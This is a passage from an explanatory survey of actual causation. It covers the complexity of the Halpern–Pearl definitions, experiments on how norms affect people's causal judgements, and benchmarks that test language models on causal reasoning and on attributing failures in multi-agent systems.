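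Causes are harder to compute under the earlier versions, the original and updated definitions, because part (b) requires the outcome to still occur under every permitted way of resetting other variables. Even checking one proposed contingency can therefore take a long search. Problems that require such a search within a search belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Most researchers believe these problems would remain hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question instantly.

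Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Complexity Results for Structure-Based Causality*, proved that the original version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. If every variable has only two values, as in the village, the problem is NP-complete. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, showed that the updated version belongs to the class D₂ᵖ when causes can be joint. Problems in D₂ᵖ require a "yes" to one Σ₂ᵖ question and a "no" to another.

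| HP version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Every cause is a single event |
| Updated | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | Dᵖ-complete |

The NESS definition for action languages avoids the search through contingencies because it works backward along one trace. But its program needs each condition written as a list of alternatives, which can be very long. In an election with 11 voters, 462 different sets of six votes form a majority, and with 101 voters, about 2 × 10²⁹ different sets of 51 votes do.

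### How hard it is to choose the best consequences

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies the same theory to moral rules and introduces it with the example of choosing ingredients at a salad bar. One could judge the ingredients one by one if each had a fixed taste value, but two delicious ingredients may be disgusting together. Finding the best salad is NP-hard, and trying every combination of 30 ingredients means considering more than a billion salads, which would take about 34 years at one salad per second.

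The consequences of actions combine in the same way. A discharge may be harmless alone and disastrous with a second one, so a program can't always judge each launch separately. Stenseke traces the difficulty of consequentialist reasoning to three sources:

- Combinations of actions: five options at each of ten steps give almost ten million plans.
- Causal inference under uncertainty: twenty unknown yes-or-no facts give more than a million possible states of the world, and the program has to weigh the consequences in each.
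- Changing and partly hidden surroundings: the program needs a plan for every sequence of observations it might make.

The third source can lead to even harder problems. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning a limited number of steps ahead with partial observation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers think it is larger.

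Stenseke finds similar obstacles for rule-based ethics and for virtue ethics, which he links to machine learning, so these obstacles are not a simple argument for replacing consequentialism with rules. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. For the NP-hard problems, this conclusion is too strong if "perfect" means only giving the right answer in cases of a realistic size. If P and NP differ, no method for solving an NP-hard problem is both always correct and fast on every input as inputs grow, but a program can still compare the village's four totals instantly. The conclusion is better supported where Stenseke relies on undecidable problems, which no program can answer correctly in every case.

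### What a program can do with limited time

Suppose thirty factories share a lake, and a supervisor wants the most valuable set of launches that keeps the total discharge below the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. But if discharges come in whole units and the threshold is 100, a program can find the exact answer with a table of about 3,000 entries instead of checking a billion combinations. Even when the numbers are too large for this, known methods find a plan within 1% of the best value in polynomial time, and a utilitarian would have little reason to object to so small a loss.

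Approximation doesn't always help. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) proved that estimating a probability to within a guaranteed error is NP-hard in the worst case for a common type of probabilistic model. Many practical models are easier, but designers have to show this for their model.

Causal verdicts are harder to approximate than totals, because an act either is a cause or isn't. A search that stops early can still be useful, since its only errors are missed causes. If a program using the modified HP definition finds suitable facts to hold fixed, it has shown that the outcome then depends on the act, which is enough to make a single event a cause. If it runs out of time first, the act may still be a cause, so a polluter whose case has a complicated causal model might escape blame only because the search was too long.

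Sampling possible histories has a similar limit. One history in which the medicine launch caused the loss shows that it possibly did, but showing that it certainly did requires ruling out every exception. Finding no exception in 1,000 harmful histories, sampled in proportion to their probability, gives 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of harmful histories. That may be enough for a practical decision, but it doesn't meet the definition of certain causation. Rare harms require more simulations, because most simulated histories will contain no harm.

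Stenseke describes the general problem as a trade-off between the best answer and one that is good enough for the time available, and gives a self-driving ambulance as an example. An ethical supervisor in such a vehicle needs a default for when its search for causes runs out of time. Permitting the action may allow a harm that a longer search would have identified, while forbidding it makes the patient wait until the search finishes.

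## How people's causal judgements depend on moral norms

An ethical supervisor of the kind described so far first finds the causes of a harm, then applies moral rules to them. People don't seem to separate these steps. We often think an act wrong because of what it caused, but Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, argue that people may also first decide that an act was wrong and conclude from this that it caused the outcome.

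### The professor and the pens

In Knobe and Fraser's story, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated email reminders. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, and there are no pens left.

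Each participant rated one of two statements, "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem", on a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) report average ratings of 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They model both acts as necessary for the problem, so both pass the but-for test, yet participants on the whole denied that the assistant caused it. Nobody had to choose between the two, so participants who saw the statement about the assistant could have agreed with it.

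A later repeat of the experiment found a smaller effect. People rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The professor scored 4.05, which is about neutral, and the assistant 2.51, so the gap shrank from 3.4 points to about 1.5. In a version of the story where professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done the same thing in both versions. With no rule broken, people on average disagreed that either person had caused the problem.

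The effect also appears in a thought experiment by Joshua Knobe. A company's mainframe crashes if two people log in at once, so the company forbids logging in from any floor but the ground floor. Lauren logs in on the ground floor and Jane on the second, at the same moment. People are more likely to say that Jane caused the crash than that Lauren did, although the crash required both logins.

*The good, the bad, and the timely* (2014) describes an experiment with a similar pair, Alice and Zoe, whose simultaneous logins have a morally neutral effect. When neither broke a rule, 81.5% of participants said that both were the cause. When Zoe broke company policy, 74 of 92 named her alone. The effect was neutral, so these participants weren't looking for someone to blame for damage. When the two logged in one after the other and broke no rule, a bad outcome by itself raised the share who said that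 neither was the cause from 9.9% to 37.3%.

### When either act would have been enough

In the pen and mainframe stories, as in a harm that needs both discharges, the outcome requires both acts. When either act is enough, as in the simultaneous launch, norms seem to have the opposite effect. In two studies reported in *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) found that people judge an abnormal act *less* of a cause when another act would have sufficed. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019) illustrates this with two committees, either of which can approve a professor's application alone. If both approve it, people see the committee that rarely approves anything as less of a cause. Researchers have studied these cases less than the ones in which both acts are necessary, according to the same paper.

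Icard and colleagues explain both patterns by the alternatives people consider when they judge a cause. People imagine what would have happened otherwise, and it is easier to imagine the professor obeying the rule than the assistant going without a pen. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes the current form of this theory, in which the mind simulates many versions of the story. In each version, an event either stays as it was or is drawn again, with more normal outcomes more likely. "Normal" covers both what people expect and what the rules allow.

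The model of Icard and colleagues then combines two scores. *Necessity* is the chance that removing the event from what actually happened would remove the outcome. *Sufficiency* is the chance that adding the event to a situation without it, in which the outcome didn't occur, would produce the outcome. If p is the event's normality, from 0 to 1, the simplest form is:

causal strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

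Suppose the speaker factory's discharge is unauthorised and has a normality of 0.2, while the medicine factory's is authorised and has a normality of 0.8. If the harm needs both discharges, each discharge has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency equal to the normality of the other. If either discharge alone is enough to cause the harm, each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

| Predicted causal strength | Speaker launch (unauthorised) | Medicine launch (authorised) |
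|---|---|---|
| Both discharges needed | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Either discharge enough | 0.20 | 0.80 |

So the model predicts that people will mainly blame the factory without a permit when the harm needs both factories, and mainly cite the factory with the permit when one factory is enough to cause it.

Less obviously, the formula also predicts that when the harm needs both discharges, losing a permit raises a factory's causal strength more if the other factory has no permit either. The rise is then from 0.36 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 if the other factory has a permit. Knobe and Icard report a study with 1,008 participants that supports this prediction. Breaking a norm made an agent seem more of a cause, and the increase was larger when the other agent had broken one too.

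People also accept a combination of events as a cause. Someone with a stomach ache might blame "the entire dessert plate" rather than the chocolate cake or the blueberry pie. In two experiments, Konuk and colleagues found that people's ratings of such combinations depend on how likely the events were and can't simply be derived from the ratings of the separate events. This lends some psychological support to Halpern's modified definition, under which the two simultaneous launches are a joint cause. But in the second experiment, existing models didn't explain the patterns in ratings for negative outcomes, and this matters because a supervisor most needs to judge harms.

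### Building normality into the definition

Halpern and Hitchcock put norms into the definition of cause itself. They start with the updated HP definition and add a ranking of *worlds* by how normal they are. A world is a complete list of values for the model's variables, such as "the professor takes a pen, the assistant doesn't, and there is no problem". They call a world in which changing an event removes the outcome a *witness* for that event, and they add two rules:

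- A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.
- The more normal an event's best witness, the more readily people will call that event a cause.

In the pen story, the witness for Professor Smith is the world where he doesn't take a pen and the assistant does. The witness for the assistant is the world where the professor takes a pen and the assistant doesn't. The first world is more normal because everyone in it follows the rules, so the professor is the better cause.

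Whether the assistant is a cause at all depends on the ranking. If it is as normal for an assistant to go without a pen as to take one, the assistant's witness is as normal as the actual world, and the assistant remains a lesser cause. But in the story, assistants typically take pens. If that makes going without one abnormal, the witness is less normal than the actual world, and the assistant isn't a cause.

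The same method can represent disagreements about omissions. A homeowner's flowers die in hot weather while she is away, and no neighbour waters them. If it is always normal not to water other people's flowers, no neighbour is a cause. If one neighbour promised to water them, the world where she keeps her promise can be at least as normal as the actual one, so her failure is a cause and the other neighbours' failures are not. A normality ranking is therefore one way to record whose job it was to repair the treatment plant.

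In the simultaneous launch case, the village keeps its water only if both factories stay idle, so the two launches share a single witness and always get the same rank. This definition therefore can't reproduce people's preference for the more normal cause when either one would have been enough.

It can also imply that neither factory's launch is a cause. Suppose the speaker launch is unauthorised and the medicine launch is what everyone expects. In the witness, the speaker factory behaves more normally than it really did, and the medicine factory less normally. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines, such a world is usually incomparable with the actual one, meaning that neither is more normal and they aren't equally normal. The witness then doesn't count, so neither launch is a cause, which is also the but-for test's result. If the modeller decides instead that launching with a broken treatment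 plant is abnormal, the witness counts and both launches are causes.

*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) objects that Halpern and Hitchcock use one ranking for both what is common and what is right. In their own paper, they answer that people easily move from one to the other, but admit that confusing the two can do harm, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands. A supervisor that used a single ranking would treat illegal discharges as more normal the more often factories got away with them.

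A definition that depends on norms may also seem to make causation subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the structural equations are the objective part, and that we should not expect objectivity from actual causation, which we use to assign responsibility after the event. David Lewis counted every event on which an outcome depends as a cause. He called singling out one of them "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about it. Both sides accept that there are facts about what depends on what, and that norms guide which causes people select. They disagree about whether "actual causation" should refer to the dependence or to the selection, and a programmer can implement both without resolving that disagreement.

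### "Caused" as another way of saying "responsible"

Perhaps the participants were judging responsibility rather than causation. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, think that when people say a person "caused" something, they usually mean that the person is responsible for it. To test this, they distinguished acts that are typical of a group from acts that are typical of the person. They reasoned that if "caused" expresses responsibility, it shouldn't matter whether everybody does the same thing, but a habit should make people more willing to say that the person caused the outcome, just as a habit of jaywalking makes someone more responsible for an accident they eventually bring about.

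Six studies tested versions of the pen story, with between 151 and 760 participants each. As predicted, people were more likely to say that a character caused the problem if he habitually took pens, but what others in his group usually did made no significant difference. In the third study, with 216 participants, habit had a stronger effect than the rule. A professor who broke the rule just this once got a lower causal rating than an assistant who was allowed to take pens and did so all the time.

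Someone who habitually takes pens may have taken more of them before the receptionist ran out, which could explain why people assign that person more causal blame. Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to remove this problem, and people still assigned more causal blame to usual acts. This result counts against any theory in which unusual acts attract causal blame. Sytsma and colleagues also warn against relying on the early evidence about typicality, which compared two separate experiments on students in different countries, one with only 18 participants.

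Wright remarks that "the cause" is often short for "the responsible cause". This gives lawyers a similar answer, that the experiments measure how people use a word and the causal stage of Wright's three-stage inquiry can stay factual. But the pen study asked whether each person "caused the problem", not who was *the* cause. Wright's point applies to that study only if it is extended to the verb "caused", as Sytsma and colleagues do.

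Other results are hard to explain this way. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an experiment by Hitchcock and Knobe in which violations of norms of proper functioning had the same effect as broken rules, and a faulty machine part isn't morally responsible for anything. The reversal in cases where either act alone is enough is also a problem, because a rule-breaker would seem more responsible than someone who followed the rules, not less. The theory about imagined alternatives predicts that reversal but not the effect of habit. None of the explanations covers all the findings, and people may well be doing more than one thing when they answer "who caused it?".

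### Responsibility in a team game

Factors other than norms also influence these judgements. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) recruited 40 people online to rate how responsible one player in a game show was for the team's result. Each player had to click a moving dot often enough within a time limit. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others had mixed rules.

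Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how far a player was from being *pivotal*, meaning that the team's result depended on that player. Lagnado and colleagues suspected that people also consider how *critical* a player is, meaning how important the player's success seems before anyone has played.

Responsibility ratings depended on both how close a player was to being pivotal and how critical the player was. When the team's rule stayed the same, the average rating was 48 if two changes were needed to make the player pivotal and 58 if one was needed. It was 82 and 90 in two situations where the player was already pivotal. When two players were equally far from being pivotal, the more critical one was rated more responsible, by 54 to 31 in one comparison and 66 to 25 in another. Chockler and Halpern's measure alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77. Combining it with criticality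 raised the correlation to 0.90, though the combined model had an adjustable weight.

These results are relevant to the factories if we treat staying idle as succeeding. In the simultaneous launch, the village keeps its water only if both factories succeed, so each is fully critical. If the harm needs both discharges, one factory's success is enough to protect the water, so each is less critical. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each factory is less responsible in the simultaneous launch than when the harm needs both discharges. Participants who compared teams with these structures, in which everyone had failed, gave the opposite order, holding a player more responsible when the team had needed every player to succeed. People might therefore blame each factory more when either discharge was enough, perhaps because each could have caused the harm alone. This is a guess, because a player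 who misses a dot breaks no rule and harms nobody.

A follow-up paper, *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023), found that judging how critical someone is already involves thinking about responsibility. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged the person who carried out a killing to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than the person who instigated it. The NESS definition for action languages stops the chain at the last agent's action, which would leave the instigator out altogether.

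### Which norms belong in the causal step

If norms are part of the concept of cause, a supervisor needs them before it can find any causes. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that this approach is limited, because some norms can't be applied until the causes are known. One can tell that Professor Smith broke the department's policy without knowing what his act caused, but not whether he broke the rule "don't cause problems". Most rules that weigh consequences have this form. Norms could also count twice, since the lack of a permit would first make the speaker launch more of a cause and then make it a worse act.

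If norms only affect which alternatives people imagine, the supervisor can compute causes without them and use normality later to decide which cause to mention. Hitchcock and Knobe think singling out an abnormal cause is useful because it shows where to intervene. In the village, the abnormal cause could be the broken treatment plant, which a crew can repair, so a report that put the plant first would be more helpful than a list of every cause.

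If "caused" means "was responsible for", the causal step can stay as it is, but the program has to word its answers carefully. A villager who asks whether the medicine factory caused the loss of water may be asking what its wastewater did or whether the factory was at fault. In the simultaneous launch, the program could answer that the factory's wastewater was enough to cut off the supply, and separately say whether launching was wrong.

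Whichever explanation is right, predicting what people say is a different task from supplying the facts for a moral verdict. *Following the FAD*, by Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, tests several formal theories of actual causation on the story of Lauren and Jane, finds that they don't match people's answers, and suggests giving norms more weight. This is sensible for describing ordinary causal talk, and perhaps also for work such as *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025). But people's answers already contain some of the moral judgement that a supervisor is supposed to work out, along with influences that it should keep out. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments by Mark Alicke in which people were more likely to say that someone had caused a bad outcome if they viewed that person negatively. A program that matched such answers perfectly would count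 an unpopular defendant as more of a cause before applying any moral rule.

Judging the facts separately can change the verdict. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), which deals with labelling data for machines that judge people, cites a study by Simon and Mahan. In that study, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first had to estimate the probability that the defendant had committed the act. A supervisor with a separate factual step may therefore reach different verdicts from people who consider everything at once, though the study doesn't show which verdicts were right.

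The experiments also weaken one argument for that factual step. Sarmiento and colleagues present their verdicts on the two factories as intuitive, but people's intuitions may shift once they learn which discharge had a permit. A better reason for calling both simultaneous launches causes is that each discharge was enough, with or without a permit. If an explicit moral rule takes the permit into account, the villagers can see how much weight the permit received and object. That is much harder if the permit has already influenced what counts as a cause.

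## How well language models judge causes and responsibility

Most AI systems that now use tools, such as web browsers and code editors, run on language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. To decide which factory caused the village to lose its water, a language model has to start from text, such as the factories' logs or a villager's complaint. It has no written list of fluents, events or equations to which a causal test could be applied.

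The model has to work out from this text what happened, in what order, and what would have happened otherwise. The last is the hardest because a log records only what happened. It may show that the medicine factory launched at noon, but not whether its wastewater alone would have brought the lake to the threshold. The model, rather than the programmer, also chooses the variables, and that choice can decide the verdict. The model may choose differently each time, and nobody can check the choice unless the model writes it down.

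### Guiding a language model with a formal definition

Early tests used stories that psychologists had written for experiments on people. In 2023, Nie and colleagues published MoCa, a collection of such stories labeled with the factors known to sway people's answers, such as broken norms. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a broad benchmark (a standard set of test questions), treats actual causation as attributing outcomes and allocating responsibility. Its evidence that models of that time had difficulty with such stories includes a 2023 study by Kıcıman and colleagues.

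*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* presents HCR-Reasoner, a method that its developers first called AC-Reason. It makes a language model write down its reading of a story before it answers a question of the form "Did X cause Y?". It has three stages:

1. The model lists the candidate causes and the outcome, and records which of them happened and in what order.
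2. For each candidate, the model answers five yes-or-no questions. Is it an actual cause under the modified HP definition? Was it necessary for the outcome? Was it sufficient? Did it break a norm? Did the agent knowingly do something with a foreseeable bad result?
3. A fixed algorithm turns these answers into a yes or no.

The algorithm treats any event that was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome as a cause. If several events were each sufficient, it picks the earliest. If they happened at the same time, it picks the one most responsible, which the model judges from norms and intentions. If the outcome needed several events, any of them counts as a cause if it broke a norm or the agent intended it. Otherwise, an event counts only if its place in the sequence makes it more responsible than all the others.

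In one test story, Janet's job is to oil a factory's machines, and she forgets one. Kate works in human resources and knows how to oil the machines, but it isn't her job. She notices that Janet missed one and does nothing. The machine breaks down, and the accepted answer is that Kate's inaction was a cause. The algorithm gives the same answer, because the machine would not have broken down if either woman had oiled it, and Kate's inaction was deliberate.

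The developers built a dataset of 1,093 such questions, HCR-Bench. They started from 133 stories with answers from experiments on people, wrote 30 new questions about the same stories, and had GPT-4o rewrite the material into 930 more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models when they used none of the method, only the first stage, the first two stages, or all three:

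| Model | No method | Events only | Events and factors | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |

Without help, DeepSeek-R1 did only slightly better than the 53.8% a program would score by always answering "yes". For most models, nearly all of the gain came from the fixed algorithm. Telling a model to think step by step didn't help consistently. The models found more than 90% of the events, so the remaining errors came mainly from the five questions in the second stage.

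These gains probably overstate the method's benefit a little. The rewritten stories reuse the originals' answers, so about 960 of the 1,093 answers don't come directly from an experiment. The developers also checked the rewritten stories with the algorithm that HCR-Reasoner uses as its last step, and every answer passed. This gives HCR-Reasoner an advantage over other methods. But GPT-4 also improved with the method, from 66.8% to 75.5%, on an older set of 187 stories that hadn't been rewritten, so the rewriting and checking can't explain all of the gains.

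HCR-Reasoner is also less formal than it sounds, because the language model itself judges whether the HP definition holds, and no program builds or solves structural equations. The developers found that few of the models gave this judgment its proper weight. GPT-4 seemed to rely instead on whether the event was necessary, which is the but-for test. The developers call for a symbolic component to identify causes. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

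*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) covers a related skill, comparing the probabilities that people and models give in causal problems. When the models reasoned in writing first, the correlation with people's answers rose to a maximum of about 0.85. But estimating how likely an effect is requires knowledge of causal regularities, and a model could do it well and still misjudge which factory polluted the lake.

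### What counts as a right answer

Four people who answered 100 of the HCR-Bench questions averaged 65.75%, lower than most of the models with the full method. The benchmark counts the majority's answer in the original experiment as correct, even if the split was 51 to 49. A model that beats the human average has therefore matched the majority more often than these four people did on average, which doesn't show that it understands causation better than people do.

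Predicting the majority is different from applying a definition correctly. Suppose both factories launch at once, only the speaker factory lacks a permit, and neither agent foresaw any harm. Under Halpern's modified definition, both launches are parts of a cause, regardless of permits. HCR-Reasoner's algorithm would compare their responsibility and presumably select only the speaker factory. Icard and colleagues found that people tend to favour the more normal act as a cause in such cases. The algorithm would therefore match neither the formal definition nor ordinary judgement, even though it raises scores across the dataset.

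None of these answers settles whether the medicine factory should have launched. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on responsibility and blame separately, because a good excuse can reduce blame without reducing responsibility. The patients' need for medicine might be such an excuse, but asking a model what caused the loss of water wouldn't show whether it had given that need proper weight.

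### Which agent made the team fail

Developers often split a task among several language-model agents, such as one that plans, one that searches the web and one that writes code. If the agents get the answer wrong, someone has to find out which one made the mistake and when. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made this into a test called failure attribution, using 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and step.

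Early results were poor. The best method in the first tests named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is the coarser measure because one agent may act many times in a run, so a prediction can name the right agent but the wrong step. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models generally scored below 10%. A small model its developers trained for the task beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

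The target in these tests is the *decisive error*. Let τ be the failed run and τ(i) the run that results from correcting step i and letting the later steps unfold from there. The decisive error is then

i* = the smallest i for which τ(i) succeeds.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in the same run may pass this test, in which case the earliest is the answer. The definition is therefore a but-for test with a tie-breaking rule, and it has the same weakness.

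Suppose a team of agents has to calculate a company's profit. One agent misreads the revenue and another misreads the costs, and either mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. Correcting only one mistake leaves the answer wrong, so the run has no decisive error, even though it has two obvious ones. Either agent could be defended in the same way as the factories, on the grounds that the failure would have happened anyway.

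The tie-break matters when correcting either of two steps would make the run succeed. Suppose an agent misreads the revenue and a checking agent approves the figure. Both steps pass the but-for test, so the definition assigns blame to the first agent because it acted earlier. A developer might gain more from repairing the checker, which could let through other agents' mistakes too.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error by sufficiency instead, as the action that puts the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows. Applied strictly, this reverses the verdict on the checker. The misread figure didn't make failure inevitable, because the checker could still have caught it, whereas the approval did. The NESS test differs from both definitions because it doesn't look for a single culprit:

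| Definition | Two mistakes, each enough | One mistake and a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that rescues the run | No step | The mistake |
| Action that makes failure inevitable | The first mistake | The failed check |
| NESS test | Both mistakes | The mistake and the failed check |

If there are two mistakes and nobody could have caught the first, the sufficiency definition identifies only the first as an error. A developer who repaired only the first agent would therefore still get the wrong profit.

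### Other ways to share out a failure

A method can draw on Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation and still have this problem. *CausalFlow* (2026), which was inspired by that account, counts a step as responsible only if replacing that step alone can turn failure into success. This leaves out the contingencies that distinguish the HP definition from the but-for test. A language model proposes the replacements, so a step can also be missed because the model fails to propose the right correction.

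Rerunning the later steps adds an element of luck. In the profit example, the second agent might read the costs correctly on the rerun, and the first mistake would then look decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by treating the run as a structural causal model in which each step has a random element. It draws a new version of a step from the same agent and measures how much the range of likely outcomes shifts. For steps that interact, it uses the Shapley value, the method that Friedenberg and Halpern use to divide a group's blame. If new versions of the two mistakes were always correct, each mistake would get half the credit for the failure. The method's developer has so far validated it only on synthetic cases.

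*DCFA* (2026) keeps the usual definition of the decisive error but looks for it by tracing chains of dependence between steps, because models that rely on their own reading of the log do worse on long runs. Tracing cannot find a decisive error, however, if every agent acted reasonably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *diffuse causation* for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and holds that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. The fishermen who each expect the others to overfish are a similar case, though whether they acted reasonably is debatable.

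The instructions to the model sometimes include rules for choosing what to blame. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) first builds a graph of how the steps depend on one another. It then instructs the model to prefer the earliest step if an error spread through the data, to consider blaming the planner if the planner kept repeating itself despite error signals, and to favour the first point that blocked recovery. The model must choose one agent and one step. These rules are sensible for debugging, but they resemble the policy choices that Wright assigns to the proximate-cause inquiry, which follows the causal question.

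Deciding which candidate causes to include is a similar choice. *ReCast* (2026) considers only the actions of models. If a search tool returned a false figure and an agent passed it on, the tool could not count as the cause, just as a broken treatment plant can't be a cause in a causal model that treats it as background.

### Reading a log and rerunning it

An error is decisive if correcting it would have saved the run, but many attribution systems don't make the correction to find out. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a language model judge instead reads the log and estimates which correction would have worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label from a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They cite an earlier study of failed runs in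 which one common label, failure to verify results, turned out to "appear frequently even in successful runs".

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the system to the moment before the suspected cause, change only what the agent sees of its history, and let it continue. Their test, which involved no language model, showed that a restored copy can differ from the original run even when nothing is deliberately changed. They saved 24 states of a simulated task and restarted each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the position of the random number generator, and once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. None of the differences changed the final grade in this test, so checking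 only the final grades would have missed them.

A benchmark can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the error. *Who&When Pro* replays the opening of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, which gives 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. But each run has only one planted error, so a model could do well on these runs and still struggle with cases where two agents each do enough on their own to ruin the result.

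When no error has been planted in a run, even experts often disagree about which step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by In, Kim and colleagues, describes a benchmark in which three experts independently marked every step that they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. An expert who thinks a team should search the web first may fault an agent for writing code, while another accepts either approach. The experts' norms therefore influenced which steps they saw as causes, much as rules about who may take pens influence whether people see Professor Smith as the cause of a shortage.

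In and colleagues asked each language model for its answer three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them. They scored the ranking from 0 to 1, giving more credit when the steps that most experts had marked came at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guesses. Combining models from different companies raised the scores. According to the researchers, earlier benchmarks made language models look incapable by accepting only one answer.

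Accepting only a single label penalises reasonable answers. Comparing a model's ranking of suspect steps with the judgements of experts who read the same log addresses this problem, but it is an easier test than predicting what correcting a step would have achieved. A model could match the experts closely and share their mistakes about the effect of a correction. Checking for this would require correcting the steps that the model ranks highest and rerunning the task.

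In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning. The claim was identical in every case, and only its apparent source changed. The experiment used maths and logic problems. If the result also holds when an agent reviews its own log, the agent would be a poor judge of whether it or another agent had caused a harm.

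### From judging to choosing

A correct judgement about causes or responsibility is useful to a supervisor only if it affects what the system does. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, compared language models' judgements with their choices in stories where two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B has a history of a habit such as heavy drinking or smoking that may have contributed to the illness. The researchers tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

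Models and people gave almost the same average rating for Patient B's responsibility for the harmful behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people said Patient A should get the kidney, while models with extended reasoning chose Patient A only 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%. Most models opted for a random choice instead. Models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9.

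Extended reasoning made most models hold Patient B more responsible, which brought their judgments of responsibility closer to people's, but not their choices. Most of the models that rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. This isn't obviously a moral mistake, since many people think that a hospital shouldn't punish patients for drinking, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the human majority is right.

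The models' judgements of responsibility were partly related to their choices. When Patient B had no way of knowing the risk, the models held Patient B much less responsible, while people's ratings hardly changed. Models without extended reasoning also chose Patient A less often, in 12.6% of cases instead of 37.4%.

Changing the causal facts had a less clear effect. In a version about hip replacement, smoking didn't cause the illness but made recovery from surgery harder. The models held the smoker much less responsible for the illness than in the kidney version, yet on average they gave the operation to the non-smoker slightly more often (23% of cases, against 16%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a few models accounted for most of it. Choosing the non-smoker more often in the hip version is also defensible, because a patient's chances of recovery can matter whatever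 caused the illness.

In these stories, the models act as study participants and judge what somebody else did in the past, whereas an ethical supervisor has to judge actions it could still take. None of the studies described here tests whether a model can identify which of its own possible actions would cause a harm and then avoid that action when it has the tools to carry it out. *ACED-Bench* (2026) comes closer in its aim, since it evaluates how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

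A researcher could use the village example as a simple test of whether a language model's knowledge of causes affects its decisions. The researcher would put the model in charge of the medicine factory, ask it whether launching would be a cause of the village losing its water, and then let it decide whether to launch. A second run would be identical except that the treatment plant works. If the model's answer changed but its decision didn't, its knowledge of the cause would not have affected the decision.
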